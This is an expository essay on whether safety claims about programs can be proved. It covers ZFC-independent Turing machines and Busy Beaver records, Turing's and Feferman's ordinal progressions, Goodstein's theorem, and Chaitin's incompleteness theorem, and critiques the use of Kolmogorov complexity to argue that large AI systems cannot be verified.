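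The reasoning is elementary, so ZFC can prove the equivalence too. If ZFC proved that Z is safe, it would therefore also prove Con(ZFC), which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent theory. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, contrast this with the halting theorem, because here the usual foundation of mathematics cannot settle the behavior of one specific machine that anybody could write down.

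ZFC already proves that Con(ZFC) implies that Z is safe. Adding Con(ZFC) to ZFC as an axiom therefore gives a theory that proves Z is safe in one more line, with no change to the program or the safety claim.

Yedidia and Aaronson conclude that "Z will run forever" is independent of ZFC (their machine halts where this one does harm). Strictly, independence also requires that ZFC not prove the opposite, and a consistent theory can still prove, falsely, that a program stops. An appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) explains that the theory's "natural numbers" may include nonstandard ones, larger than every ordinary number, and that the program stops only after a nonstandard number of steps. According to Salehi and Seraji, the exact condition for independence is that the theory remain consistent when its own consistency statement is added. If ZFC were consistent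 but failed this condition, it would falsely prove that Z does harm.

An engineer who had to ship Z would delete line 2. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the shortened program safe, because that program contains no harmful operation. If ZFC is consistent, nobody could tell the two programs apart by running them.

### How small such a machine can be

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, so the number of states is a rough measure of the program's length. Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit small machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, with 7,910 states and two symbols. The machine searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, who showed that the statement's truth would imply that ZFC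 is consistent. Yedidia and Aaronson chose this search over listing the theorems of ZFC because they expected that coding the axioms and the rules of logic would take too many states. They wrote the search in a programming language they designed and compiled it into states. They estimate that without their space-saving methods the machine would have needed tens of thousands of states, and possibly millions.

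In the same month Stefan O'Rear went back to the direct approach and needed only 748 states. The table of records in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* then lists Johannes Riebel's machine with 745 states in 2023 and Andrew Wade's with 432 in August 2025. In October 2026 the record fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and then 215 states. AI models helped to find some of these machines and to check most of them. The 215-state machine, which Vladimir Reshetnikov got on 21 October, is the smallest in the table, and its complete instructions fit in about 500 bytes.

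The earlier records were less secure. In notes on machines down to 432 states, Ligocki warns that small bugs could affect any of them, since as far as he knew nobody had attempted a formal verification. The 7,910-state machine also depends on a result for which Friedman has published no proof. The three latest machines have proofs checked in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq.

It isn't always obvious which theory such a machine tests. O'Rear's, Riebel's and Wade's machines leave out the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity, which forbids a set from being a member of itself. House explains why leaving them out makes no difference. Any proof that uses regularity can be translated into one that doesn't by restricting every statement in it to sets built up in stages from the empty set. A contradiction in the full theory would therefore translate into one in the reduced theory.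 A similar translation removes the axiom of choice.

The Busy Beaver Challenge proved, and checked in Rocq, that every machine with up to five states, started on a blank tape, either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), but according to BusyBeaverWiki, the proof uses nothing that ZF lacks. The smallest machine that ZFC cannot settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states. Scott Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF cannot settle some machine with 20 states, and that 10 states are enough for PA to fail in the same way.

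A smaller machine can be easier to prove things about than a larger one. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on news of a 192-state machine that looks for a contradiction in New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. A proof in Lean, another proof assistant, shows that New Foundations is no stronger than a theory that ZFC proves consistent. ZFC therefore proves that the 192-state machine never halts, so the machine doesn't set a new record for ZFC despite its smaller size. The table below compares it with three machines from BusyBeaverWiki, assuming that all four theories are consistent.

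| Theory the machine searches | States | Does ZFC prove that it never halts? |
|---|---|---|
| New Foundations | 192 | Yes |
| ZF | 215 | No |
| A small set theory that contains PA | 372 | Yes |
| ZFC with arbitrarily large "subtle" cardinals | 493 | No |

### Unprovable in which theory

Independence is relative to a theory, so a stronger theory may supply the missing proof. For example, PA does not prove that the version of Z that searches PA instead of ZFC is safe, but ZFC does. The ZFC proof defines what it means for a statement of PA to be true of the natural numbers, which form a set in ZFC. Every axiom of PA is true, every rule of inference preserves truth, and "0 = 1" is false, so "0 = 1" never appears in the search. This is an invariance argument like the one about the running total that stays even, with truth in place of evenness. PA can't reproduce it because no formula of arithmetic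 defines truth for all statements of arithmetic.

Stronger set theories give such an explanation of why Z is safe, while the one-line proof from Con(ZFC) does not. If we add an axiom that there is an "inaccessible" cardinal, an infinity too large for ZFC to prove that it exists, then there is a set in which every axiom of ZFC is true, and the same invariance argument applies to Z.

Adding a single fact about numbers can also let a theory prove a stronger one consistent. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Oscar Cunningham observed that if an n-state machine tests a theory's consistency, PA together with the true value of BB(n) proves the theory consistent. The proof is to run the machine for BB(n) steps and check that it hasn't halted, which means that it never will and so never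 finds a contradiction. A 215-state machine tests ZFC, so PA with the true value of BB(215) as an extra axiom would prove ZFC consistent. But nobody can recognise that value without first determining whether each 215-state machine halts.

### Turing's and Feferman's sequences

Adding Con(ZFC) to ZFC produces another formal theory, and a program that searches the new theory for contradictions escapes it in the same way. One can then add the new theory's consistency too, and continue. Franzén (2014), in *Transfinite Progressions*, remarks that the idea of repeating this without end arose naturally as soon as Gödel's theorem appeared. Starting from PA, the sequence is:

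- T(0) = PA
- T(1) = T(0) + Con(T(0))
- T(2) = T(1) + Con(T(1)), and so on through the finite numbers
- T(ω) = all the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) and the rest together
- T(ω+1) = T(ω) + Con(T(ω))

Here ω is the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend counting beyond the finite numbers, so the sequence can continue to ω+2, to twice ω, and much further. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked how much such sequences can prove. Every true statement of the same form as a safety claim has a proof at stage ω+1 of some version of the sequence.

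Since T(ω) has infinitely many axioms, a finite formula can refer to them only through a program that lists them. Many different programs list the same axioms, and each gives its own way of writing "T(ω) is consistent". *Ordinal Logics and Gödel Sentences*, an online article, identifies this as the source of the trouble, since the theory at stage ω+1 depends on which program one uses.

Turing's theorem exploits this freedom. Suppose that S is a safe system. We can write a program L that lists axioms while it tests S. At step n, L checks the first n combinations of input and running time for S. If none of them is bad, L outputs the nth axiom of T(ω). If one is bad, L outputs "0 = 1". Because S is safe, L lists precisely the axioms of T(ω). Now add the axiom "the theory that L lists is consistent". The new theory proves that S is safe, because a bad run of S would have put "0 = 1" on the list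 and made the listed theory inconsistent. (Turing's sequences don't allow "0 = 1" as an entry. The usual proof inserts the claim that the listed theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a theory that contains this claim about itself is inconsistent.)

This proof is valid but gives no information about S. Accepting the new axiom requires believing that L never outputs "0 = 1", and the only reason to believe that is that S is safe. The same construction applied to an unsafe system also produces a "proof" of safety, but in an inconsistent theory. A verifier that accepted proofs from any version of the sequence would therefore accept every system. To use the sequences properly, it would have to reject the versions with a defective list of axioms, and no program can do that in general.

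Turing was aware of the difficulty. He hoped to confine mathematical intuition to a single kind of step, recognising that an expression describes an ordinal, and to make the rest routine. But that one step can amount to answering the original question. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing’s Centenary*, calls the results equivocal and suspects that they disappointed Turing. Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, argues more generally that the choice of representation is crucial and that the method doesn't serve its purpose without a clear rationale for that choice.

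Turing's sequences can't prove every true liveness claim, such as "this program halts on every input", however far they go, because consistency statements are too weak. Solomon Feferman, who returned to the subject in the late 1950s, replaced these statements with a reflection principle, which for every formula φ adds the axiom "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". In 1962 he proved that suitable repetitions of this step, starting from PA, yield every true statement of arithmetic. Lafitte gives the number of repetitions required as the infinite ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2025) call Feferman's result mysterious and often overlooked, and give two new proofs of it in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem*.

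Feferman's theorem doesn't conflict with Gödel's, since no program can list all the suitable versions of the sequence. Later work restricted the choice by a condition that Feferman calls autonomy, under which a sequence may use a representation of an ordinal only after an earlier stage has proved that it is one. This prevents the cheating but makes the method incomplete, because a program can then list everything the method proves, and Gödel's first theorem applies to the method as a whole.

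### Reasons to believe an added axiom

ZFC does not prove that Z is safe, but a stronger theory can. Anyone who acts on a safety proof in ZFC already relies on ZFC being consistent, and that is all they need to conclude that Z is safe. It is fair to ask why anyone should believe the stronger theory, but for this reason the objection has little force in the case of Z.

The theory ZFC + Con(ZFC) requires slightly more trust than ZFC, since it is inconsistent if ZFC proves that Z does harm. But people who think ZFC is sound don't believe it proves this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* notes that if a sequence's starting axioms are true, so is every theory in it that comes from a genuine notation for an ordinal. A person who accepts PA as true therefore takes no extra risk by going from T(0) to T(1) or from T(1) to T(2), and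 the risk comes only from accepting a notation that isn't genuine.

The objection is much stronger for axioms that people propose independently, such as those asserting that very large infinities exist. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that one such axiom, which William Reinhardt had suggested a few years earlier, contradicts ZFC. Any safety proof that relied on it would have been worthless. Even for ZFC, part of the reason for confidence is that mathematicians have used it for a century without finding a contradiction, and a safety proof is supposed to improve on that kind of track record. Still, an engineer who relies on ZFC shares the risk that it is inconsistent with most of mathematics, and that risk is tiny compared with the risk of having described the system's surroundings wrongly.

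### What verified software needs

Formal verification of real programs seems to need nothing like this. The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose logic is weaker than ZFC. The CompCert compiler, which translates C programs into machine code, has a proof in Rocq. Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, but this doesn't mean that CompCert's proof requires exotic axioms. As with the five-state machines, the strength of a proof assistant is only an upper limit on what a proof done in it needs. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet and others finished translating the five-state proof from Rocq into Lean in July 2026, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, so that proof doesn't depend on any peculiarity of Rocq.

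Most steps in software proofs are inductions on how long a program has run or on the structure of finite data such as lists and trees. PA can represent this data as numbers, and its induction axiom covers arguments of this kind. This is an informal judgement, since verification teams rarely have a reason to work out the weakest theory that would suffice. In 1999 Friedman conjectured, more broadly, that every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* that concerns only finite objects has a proof in a theory far weaker than PA.

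However, there are natural statements about programs that PA does not prove. The standard example is Goodstein's theorem. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps climbing for an extremely long time. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps this takes has more than 120 million digits.

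Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence from every starting number eventually reaches 0. The proof replaces the changing base with ω, which turns each term into an ordinal. For example, 4 = 2² becomes ω^ω, and 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. Changing the base does not change this ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the original sequence must reach 0. This argument works in ZFC. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, although for each particular starting number PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, by computing its finitely many terms.

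Goodstein's theorem is a liveness claim. PA cannot prove it because the number of steps a sequence takes to end, as a function of its starting number, grows faster than any function that PA can prove to be defined everywhere. Useful software has to finish within a time that somebody is willing to wait. A proof that a controller responds within ten seconds does not involve such growth, so PA's inability to prove Goodstein's theorem is weak evidence that it would have difficulty with controllers.

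Friedman's statement about graphs is a closer match for a safety claim, because a program can recognise a counterexample in finite time. Lafitte cites statements like it as evidence that incompleteness affects normal mathematics, contrary to the common view. He agrees that Gödel's original examples are unnatural, in that no mathematician ever came across one by accident. Friedman's examples are about ordinary mathematical objects, but he found them by looking for statements that ZFC cannot prove. Nobody has encountered one while verifying software.

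Proof checkers are an exception. Weak theories can prove that a checker accepts only texts that follow the rules of a theory T, which is an ordinary correctness claim. But the claim that the checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1 restates Con(T), so T does not prove it if T is consistent. People who verify proof checkers do run into this limit. John Harrison wrote HOL Light, a proof assistant in practical use. To verify the consistency of its logic in 2006, he needed a stronger theory, which he got by adding an explicit axiom about large sets to HOL Light.

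### Not found in practice, and not impossible

Apart from proof checkers, there seems to be no known case of engineered software whose safety claim is true but unprovable in ZFC. Such software could still be built, though. For example, an AI agent that searches for contradictions in ZFC, and is allowed to send an email if it finds one, would satisfy "never sends an email" only if ZFC is consistent.

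A very short program can raise a very hard question even if nobody designed it to. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes Antihydra, one of the huge but finite number of six-state machines, which was discovered in June 2024. Determining whether it halts requires solving a problem that resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult question about what happens when one repeatedly halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds 1. The wiki treats Antihydra's problem as open, but it may have a proof in PA that nobody has found, and there is no evidence that it is independent of any theory.

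The lack of known examples is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who fail to prove a safety claim can't tell from that failure whether the claim is independent of ZFC or just hard to prove. To show that it is independent, they would need a proof in a stronger theory. Since an independent safety claim is true, that proof would also show, in the stronger theory, that the system is safe.

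## What Chaitin's theorem measures

If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the program Z is safe, even though Z is tiny. Many people expect proofs to fail instead for systems that are too large and intricate. *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Chaitin, 1971) connects provability with complexity, but its theorem limits proofs of only one kind of statement, and ordinary safety claims are not of that kind. The theorem therefore does not show that ZF can prove little about a large AI model, even though the model takes up hundreds of billions of bytes and a machine that searches through every proof in ZF needs only about 500.

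### The shortest program for a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. The programs take no input and are written as strings of bits in some fixed language. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) gives the example of the pattern 000101 repeated a million times, which is six million bits long but can be printed by a short program with a loop. The binary digits of π look patternless, but their complexity is also low because a short program computes them. A string without any regularity needs a program about as long as itself, essentially the instruction "print" followed by the string.

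K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If an interpreter for language B, written in language A, takes 50,000 bits, putting it in front of any B program turns that program into an A program. K(x) measured in A therefore exceeds K(x) measured in B by at most about 50,000 bits, whatever x is. An interpreter for A written in B gives a similar limit in the other direction. This difference hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it makes K(x) nearly meaningless for a string of a hundred bits. For any string, one can design a language in which it has a one-bit program.

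Nearly all strings are almost incompressible. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n−10) − 1 programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 1,024 n-bit strings have K(x) < n − 10. With 20 in place of 10, the fraction is less than one in a million. The argument only counts short programs, so it holds for every programming language.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to find and print the first string with K(x) > B, for any number B. Writing B into the second program takes only about log B bits, so when B is large, the whole program is much shorter than B bits. The string it prints would then have K(x) < B, which is a contradiction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) presents this as a formal version of Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest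 number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables.

### A program that searches for a proof

Chaitin's theorem comes from modifying this argument so that the program searches for proofs that a string has high complexity, instead of computing the complexity. For every consistent formal theory T containing Robinson arithmetic (Q), there is a number c such that T cannot prove "K(x) > c" for any string x. The smallest such c is called the theory's characteristic constant.

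To prove the theorem, we write a program that contains a number n and goes through the proofs in T one by one. If it finds a proof of "K(x) > n" for some string x, it prints x and stops. Most of the program describes T and checks proofs, and the length of this part doesn't depend on n. The rest is the number n, which takes few bits to write even when n is large. So we can choose an n larger than the length of the whole program.

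Suppose, for illustration, that the search program takes 20,000 bits, not counting the number n, and that n is 30,000. In binary, 30,000 has 15 digits, and a simple code that also marks where the number ends takes about 30 bits. The whole program is then about 20,030 bits long. If T proved "K(x) > 30,000" for any x, the program would eventually find such a proof and print the string in it. That string would then have a program of only about 20,030 bits. T could prove this too, by tracing the finite run, so T would prove both that K(x) is above 30,000 and that it isn't. So if T is consistent, the search never ends, and T doesn't prove "K(x) > 30,000" for any x.

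But the statement K(x) > 30,000 is true of nearly every million-bit string x. There are fewer than 2^30,001 programs of up to 30,000 bits, so less than 1 in 2^969,999 of the million-bit strings have K(x) ≤ 30,000. The same figures work if 30,000 is replaced by any n from about 20,030 upwards, so the characteristic constant in this example is at most about 20,030. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen 1998) showed that the constant's exact value depends on how one codes programs.

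If T is consistent but unsound, it could refute some of these true statements, but only for a limited number of strings. Salehi and Seraji note that even Q can prove that a given number of programs can't output a larger number of different strings. A consistent theory can therefore prove "K(x) ≤ 30,000" for fewer than 2^30,001 strings, and for all the others the question is independent of T.

The logician Martin Davis called the theorem a dramatic extension of Gödel's. In one respect it is weaker, because it does not identify any of the unprovable truths. Gödel's proof, like the construction of Fenner's program Search, turns a description of T into a specific unprovable statement. Salehi and Seraji show that a suitable c can also be calculated from a description of T, but that no algorithm can then supply a string x for which "K(x) > c" is true. With such an algorithm, one could start with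 Q, add the resulting truth as an axiom, apply the algorithm to the enlarged theory, and so on. A program could list all the added axioms, and together with Q they would form a consistent theory that proved arbitrarily high lower bounds on complexity, which Chaitin's theorem rules out.

### What the theory can still prove

The theorem rules out proofs that a particular object has no short description, but not proofs that an object has one. You can prove that K(x) ≤ n by producing a program of at most n bits and tracing its run until it prints x. Chaitin pointed out in 1974 that a program can list every true statement of this form by running more and more programs for longer and longer.

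The theorem also doesn't prevent a theory from proving other things about an object whose complexity it can't establish. Let N be a number whose million binary digits came from tossing a coin. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that N + 1 = 1 + N, because it proves this for every number. That proof doesn't use the digits of N, but PA also proves exactly how many of the digits are 1s and whether N is divisible by 7, both of which depend on all the digits. These proofs are long calculations that get longer as N does, but they don't need any more axioms.

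The same is true of safety claims. Suppose the program that adds 2 or 4 to a running total at each step now chooses between them by reading a million random bits stored in its own text, starting over when they run out. The program's text almost certainly has a complexity close to a million. PA still proves that the total never reaches 7, by the same argument about even numbers as before. With the illustrative figures above, a theory that could not prove the program's complexity to be over 30,000 could easily prove the program safe.

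The huge program has a safety proof in PA and the tiny program Z has none in ZFC, which is the opposite of what we would expect from their sizes. Large systems are harder to analyse in practice, but the size of K(x) does not determine whether a safety claim about x can be proved.

Chaitin's theorem does matter for specifications that are themselves about compressibility. For example, nobody could prove in T that a compressed file of a million bits is as short as it can be. One can also build a system whose safety depends on such a fact. Let G be a program that stores a million-bit string x, runs every program of up to 30,000 bits side by side, and calls HarmHumans() if one of them outputs x and stops. Then G is safe exactly when K(x) > 30,000. With the same figures, and if T contains PA, G is safe for nearly every choice of x, but T does not prove it safe for any of them. This construction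 gives many more systems that are safe but cannot be proved safe than Gödel's theorem does, although all of them are variations on a single contrived design.

### Strings chosen by tossing a coin

Anyone who picked the string x for G by tossing a coin a million times could be confident that G was safe, even without a proof. The probability that K(x) ≤ 30,000 is less than 1 in 2^969,999, far smaller than the probability that a proof checker has a bug. PA can prove that so few strings are this compressible, but T cannot prove that the string that came up is not one of them. Chaitin (1982) also observes, in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, that somebody with a coin can easily produce a string that is almost certainly random but that a given theory can't prove to be random.

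This suggests that one could strengthen a theory by tossing a coin n times and adding the axiom "K(x) ≥ n − 1000", where x is the resulting string. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) studies the effect of doing this to PA. The new axiom is false with probability below 2^−1000, so even repeating the procedure a million times carries a negligible risk of adding a false axiom. If n is large enough, PA cannot prove the axiom, so the enlarged theory is stronger.

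The new axiom does not help prove a safety claim chosen beforehand. Suppose that PA together with the new axiom proves some fixed statement for more than a 2^−1000 share of the possible strings. PA proves that a smaller share than that are compressible, so at least one of these strings must satisfy its axiom. The statement follows whichever string it is, so PA can prove the statement by cases, without any coin tosses. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of such random choices, if a fixed statement becomes provable with a probability greater than the accepted risk of error, PA alone already proves it.

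Random axioms may still shorten proofs, since a proof that goes through all the cases can be exponentially longer than a proof from one random axiom. Bienvenu and colleagues show that random axioms do shorten proofs in this way unless two classes of computational problems, NP and PSPACE, are the same, which few computer scientists expect.

### Ten pounds of axioms

Chaitin drew a much broader lesson from his theorem. In the 1974 paper he wrote that, in some circumstances, axioms containing fewer than t bits of information cannot yield theorems that amount to t bits. In the 1982 paper he said he would like to be able to say that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. But in the same paper he thanked John McCarthy and Jacob Schwartz for making him realise that Gödel's theorem is no obstacle to a practical AI system based on formal logic, which he imagined as an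 intelligent proof checker.

The argument that an AI system is too complex for our theories to prove anything about it depends on the broader lesson, the false principle that a theory cannot prove statements much more complex than itself. The argument is right that a statement about a particular system has to specify the system, and so is at least roughly as complex as the system. But "N + 1 = 1 + N" is also at least roughly as complex as N, because N can be read off from it, and PA proves it for every N, including those far more complex than PA.

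Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, traces the criticism of the principle to Michiel van Lambalgen, who argued in 1989 that Chaitin's mathematics does not support his philosophical conclusions. In particular, van Lambalgen denied that the complexity of a set of axioms is a good measure of the information in it. In 1996 Don Fallis gave a general argument against the principle. Only finitely many statements have a complexity below any given number, because only finitely many programs are that short. A theory like PA proves infinitely many statements, so all but finitely many of its theorems are more complex than the theory.

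Raatikainen traced the error to a confusion between two kinds of weight. The ten pounds are the complexity of the axioms as a text. In Chaitin's theorem, the twenty pounds correspond to the number n in "K(x) > n", which is the complexity the statement attributes to x, not the complexity of the statement itself. Similarly, a true statement that a ship weighs 50,000 tonnes can fit on a postcard.

By 1992 Chaitin had noticed the problem with "N + 1 = 1 + N". As Salehi recounts, Chaitin accepted that any axioms with infinitely many consequences must have consequences of arbitrarily high complexity, and proposed a narrower principle, that one cannot prove a theorem much more complex than the axioms *and know* that one has done so. PA proves that N + 1 = 1 + N for a random N of a million digits, but (if its characteristic constant is well below a million) it can't prove that this theorem is complex.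 Chaitin then narrowed the principle further, to the claim that axioms of complexity N cannot prove that a specific object has complexity substantially greater than N. Salehi points out that this claim is just Chaitin's theorem.

The argument about AI starts from the premise that the AI system is much more complex than the theory. That premise is a lower bound on K, so Chaitin's theorem may prevent the theory from proving it. The theorem has no bearing on the argument's conclusion.

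Counting the bits in a set of axioms does work in one setting. Chaitin showed in 1974 that about n bits of axioms are both necessary and sufficient to settle, for every program of up to n bits, whether it halts. A single axiom giving the number h of these programs that halt is enough, because one can run all the programs side by side until h of them have stopped, and the rest must then run forever. This is probably the best case for the image of ten pounds of axioms, because here one gets out only what one puts in. But the n bits are needed to settle every program of up to n bits, and proving one program safe may not require any new axioms.

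### A repair that excludes nothing

Chaitin's principle had an obvious appeal, and in 2005 Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, tried to save it by changing the measure. They accepted that "n + 1 = 1 + n" refutes the original version, but observed that such statements are complex only because they contain long numbers. They therefore subtracted the length of the statement from its complexity:

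δ(x) = K(x) − (length of x)

As n grows, the complexity of "n + 1 = 1 + n" grows without limit, but so does its length, and δ stays below a fixed bound. Calude and Jürgensen proved that for any sound theory of the usual kind there is a number N such that the theory cannot prove any sentence with δ greater than N.

Salehi found a simple objection. For any sentence S, however complex, every theory of arithmetic proves "if 0 = 1, then S", because anything follows from a contradiction. (Salehi uses a purely logical contradiction instead of 0 = 1, so that every theory proves the sentence.) The new sentence is only a few symbols longer than S and at most slightly less complex, since a short addition to any program that prints it gives a program that prints S. So its δ is at most slightly lower than that of S. If S were far enough above the bound, "if 0 = 1, then S" would be above it too, and by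 this measure a trivial theorem would be unprovable.

Calude and Jürgensen's theorem can still be true, because there may be no sentences above the bound. *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (Grenet, 2009), which corrects some of their definitions and fills a gap in the proof, shows why. The definition of K used here requires each program to mark its own end. For arbitrary strings, this lengthens the program by an amount that grows with the length of the string, so δ has no upper limit. For grammatical sentences the added length is fixed, because a short ungrammatical ending such as "++" can show where the sentence stops. Grenet notes that the resulting bound on complexity holds for all well-formed formulas, whether they are provable, unprovable or false. The strings that exceed the bound are not sentences, so it is clear without the theorem that a theory does not prove them.

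Lowering the bound would not help, because Salehi's construction shows that any limit on the δ of theorems also limits the δ of all sentences, to within a small constant. Calude and Jürgensen offer Chaitin's statements, "K(x) > n" for large n, as sentences above the bound, but by Grenet's argument these also fall below it.

The same problem affects the conclusion that the probability of a true sentence of length n being provable tends to zero as n grows. The proof in Calude and Jürgensen compares the number of theorems of length n with the number of all strings of n symbols, so it doesn't show that nearly all truths, or nearly all true safety claims, are unprovable. Most strings of n symbols are gibberish, and by Grenet's bound the share that are sentences of any kind also tends to zero. Putting "if 0 = 1, then" in front of any sentence produces a theorem, so if that prefix takes m symbols,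 there are at least as many theorems of length n + m as there are sentences, true or false, of length n. This makes it hard to maintain that the share of sentences that are provable tends to zero.

### Weights that do obey the principle

Salehi also asks whether any way of weighing theories satisfies Chaitin's original principle, that no theory proves anything heavier than itself. K(x) does not. A contradiction proves every statement, so under the principle no statement could be heavier than a contradiction. But "0 = 1" is one of the simplest statements, and K(x) has no maximum. More generally, Salehi shows that any whole-number weight that satisfies the principle takes only finitely many values.

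Some weights do satisfy it. Giving everything the same weight works but is useless. Another way is to choose a particular mathematical structure and give a theory weight 0 if all its axioms are true in that structure and weight 1 if they aren't. If T weighs 0 and a statement weighs 1, T doesn't prove the statement, because the statement is false in a structure where T's axioms are true. Mathematicians usually show that something is unprovable in this way. For example, multiplication of suitable matrices obeys all the axioms of group theory, but the order of the factors affects the result, so the axioms don't imply that xy = yx.

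Salehi's most discriminating weight uses a numbered list of all sentences. The weight of a theory is the sum of 1/2^n over every n for which the theory proves the nth sentence. If T proves all the axioms of U, then T proves everything U does and weighs at least as much. Two theories have equal weight only if they prove exactly the same sentences. This restores the principle in full, but calculating the weight requires knowing what the theory proves. Salehi shows that, in ordinary first-order logic, no program can calculate weights that obey the principle and always differ between theories that are not equivalent. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when its negation is equivalent to a contradiction, so comparing two such weights would decide whether any given sentence is a logical truth, which no program can do. Salehi knows of no proof of unprovability that has used such a weight.

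Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, looks for a vindication elsewhere, in the work of Bienvenu and colleagues on complexity statements as axioms. Random strings give weak axioms, but Bienvenu and colleagues found that carefully chosen strings give very strong ones. PA together with all true statements of the form "K(x) > n" proves every true statement that has the same form as a safety claim. Higher bounds are also more powerful in one sense. For each n, a single well-chosen axiom "K(x) > n" about an n-bit string is enough to prove all true statements "K(y) > n − c", where c is a fixed constant. But even all the true statements "K(x) > n" for a given n are not enough to prove any statement "K(y) > n + c".

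This is closer to what Chaitin wanted, since heavier axioms of this kind do prove more. However, an axiom's weight is again the number in its statement. Bienvenu and colleagues show that the result fails for other choices of string, even if one adds many axioms at once, and that it depends on knowing the complexity very precisely. Porter considers this a more promising defence of Chaitin than earlier ones but concludes that it fails. According to Salehi, Porter does obtain a version of the principle but describes it as much weaker than the original.

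Porter suggests reading the theorem as a trade-off in the definition of randomness. A weak definition might require only that every block of ten digits occur about equally often. We can check that by counting, but a string with a very short program can pass. Under a definition strong enough to exclude every string with a short program, we can no longer certify that a particular string is random.

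## What fixes the size of Chaitin's limit

The characteristic constant of a theory T is the smallest number c such that T proves "K(x) > c" for no string x. It does not measure the theory's capacity, though it is easy to assume that a theory with a constant of 20,000 can deal with systems of up to 20,000 bits and that a better theory can deal with larger ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), for example, describes a threshold of complexity beyond which a given verifier cannot certify cases that comply with a policy. A measure of capacity would not depend on arbitrary choices of coding, and it would be higher for theories that can prove much more. Raatikainen argued in 1998 that the constant meets neither condition.

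### Renumbering the programs

Raatikainen measures complexity by a program's number instead of its length. He numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and defines the complexity of x, written here as N(x) to distinguish it from K(x), as the smallest number of a program that outputs x. If programs are listed in order of length, an L-bit program has a number of roughly 2^L. Chaitin's theorem holds for N(x) by the same proof. The list can be in any order, as long as an algorithm can translate its numbers into those of a standard list and back.

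He first makes the constant 0. For a theory T, such as ZFC, he uses a program E that searches T's proofs for a statement of the form "N(x) > 0" and, if it finds one, prints x and stops. He moves E to the front of the list as number 0, which shifts the programs that were ahead of it back one place. (The search has to refer to this new list, but a theorem of Kleene's lets a program refer to its own text.) If T proved "N(x) > 0" for any x, E would find such a proof and print the string in it. That string would have complexity 0, because program 0 prints it. T could prove this by tracing the run, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves no such statement, and its constant is 0. A list made for ZFC also gives Peano arithmetic (PA) and Robinson arithmetic (Q) the constant 0, since ZFC proves everything about numbers that they do.

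Another list of programs can make the constant as large as one likes. The list could start with a program that prints a description of T's axioms, followed by a billion programs that obviously do nothing, and then one that prints "1" and stops. T can prove that none of the earlier programs prints "1", and therefore that N(1) > 1,000,000,000, even though the description of its axioms has complexity 0. This contradicts the popular idea that a theory cannot prove anything to be more complex than its own axioms. Chaitin's exact statement allows for an extra amount that depends on the coding, which here is at least a billion.

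Both tricks also work for K(x). For the first, we can design a language in which the text "1" runs the search program, and "0" followed by any ordinary program runs that program. Every ordinary program becomes only one bit longer, but T's constant is now 1. For the second, we can require every program in an ordinary language to begin with a million extra zeros, which raises K(x) by a million for every x.

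The language with the one-bit search program shows that the constant does not limit the size of the systems a theory can handle. If it did, ZFC could not prove the safety of any system with a complexity above 1 in that language. But ZFC still proves that the program that adds 2s and 4s never reaches a total of 7. That claim does not involve K(x), so changing how we measure K(x) does not affect the proof.

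Raatikainen grants that his codings are bizarre, but replies that no coding is uniquely natural, and that even changing the arbitrary order in which one numbers a machine's instructions may change the constant radically. This is plausible for N(x), since ten extra bits multiply a program's number by about a thousand. The constant varies less when measured in bits. If a theory can prove the 50,000-bit interpreters from the earlier example correct, switching between two languages changes its constant by at most 50,000 bits, which is still a lot. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), an introduction to the subject, roughly estimates that the limit is no more than 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and language.

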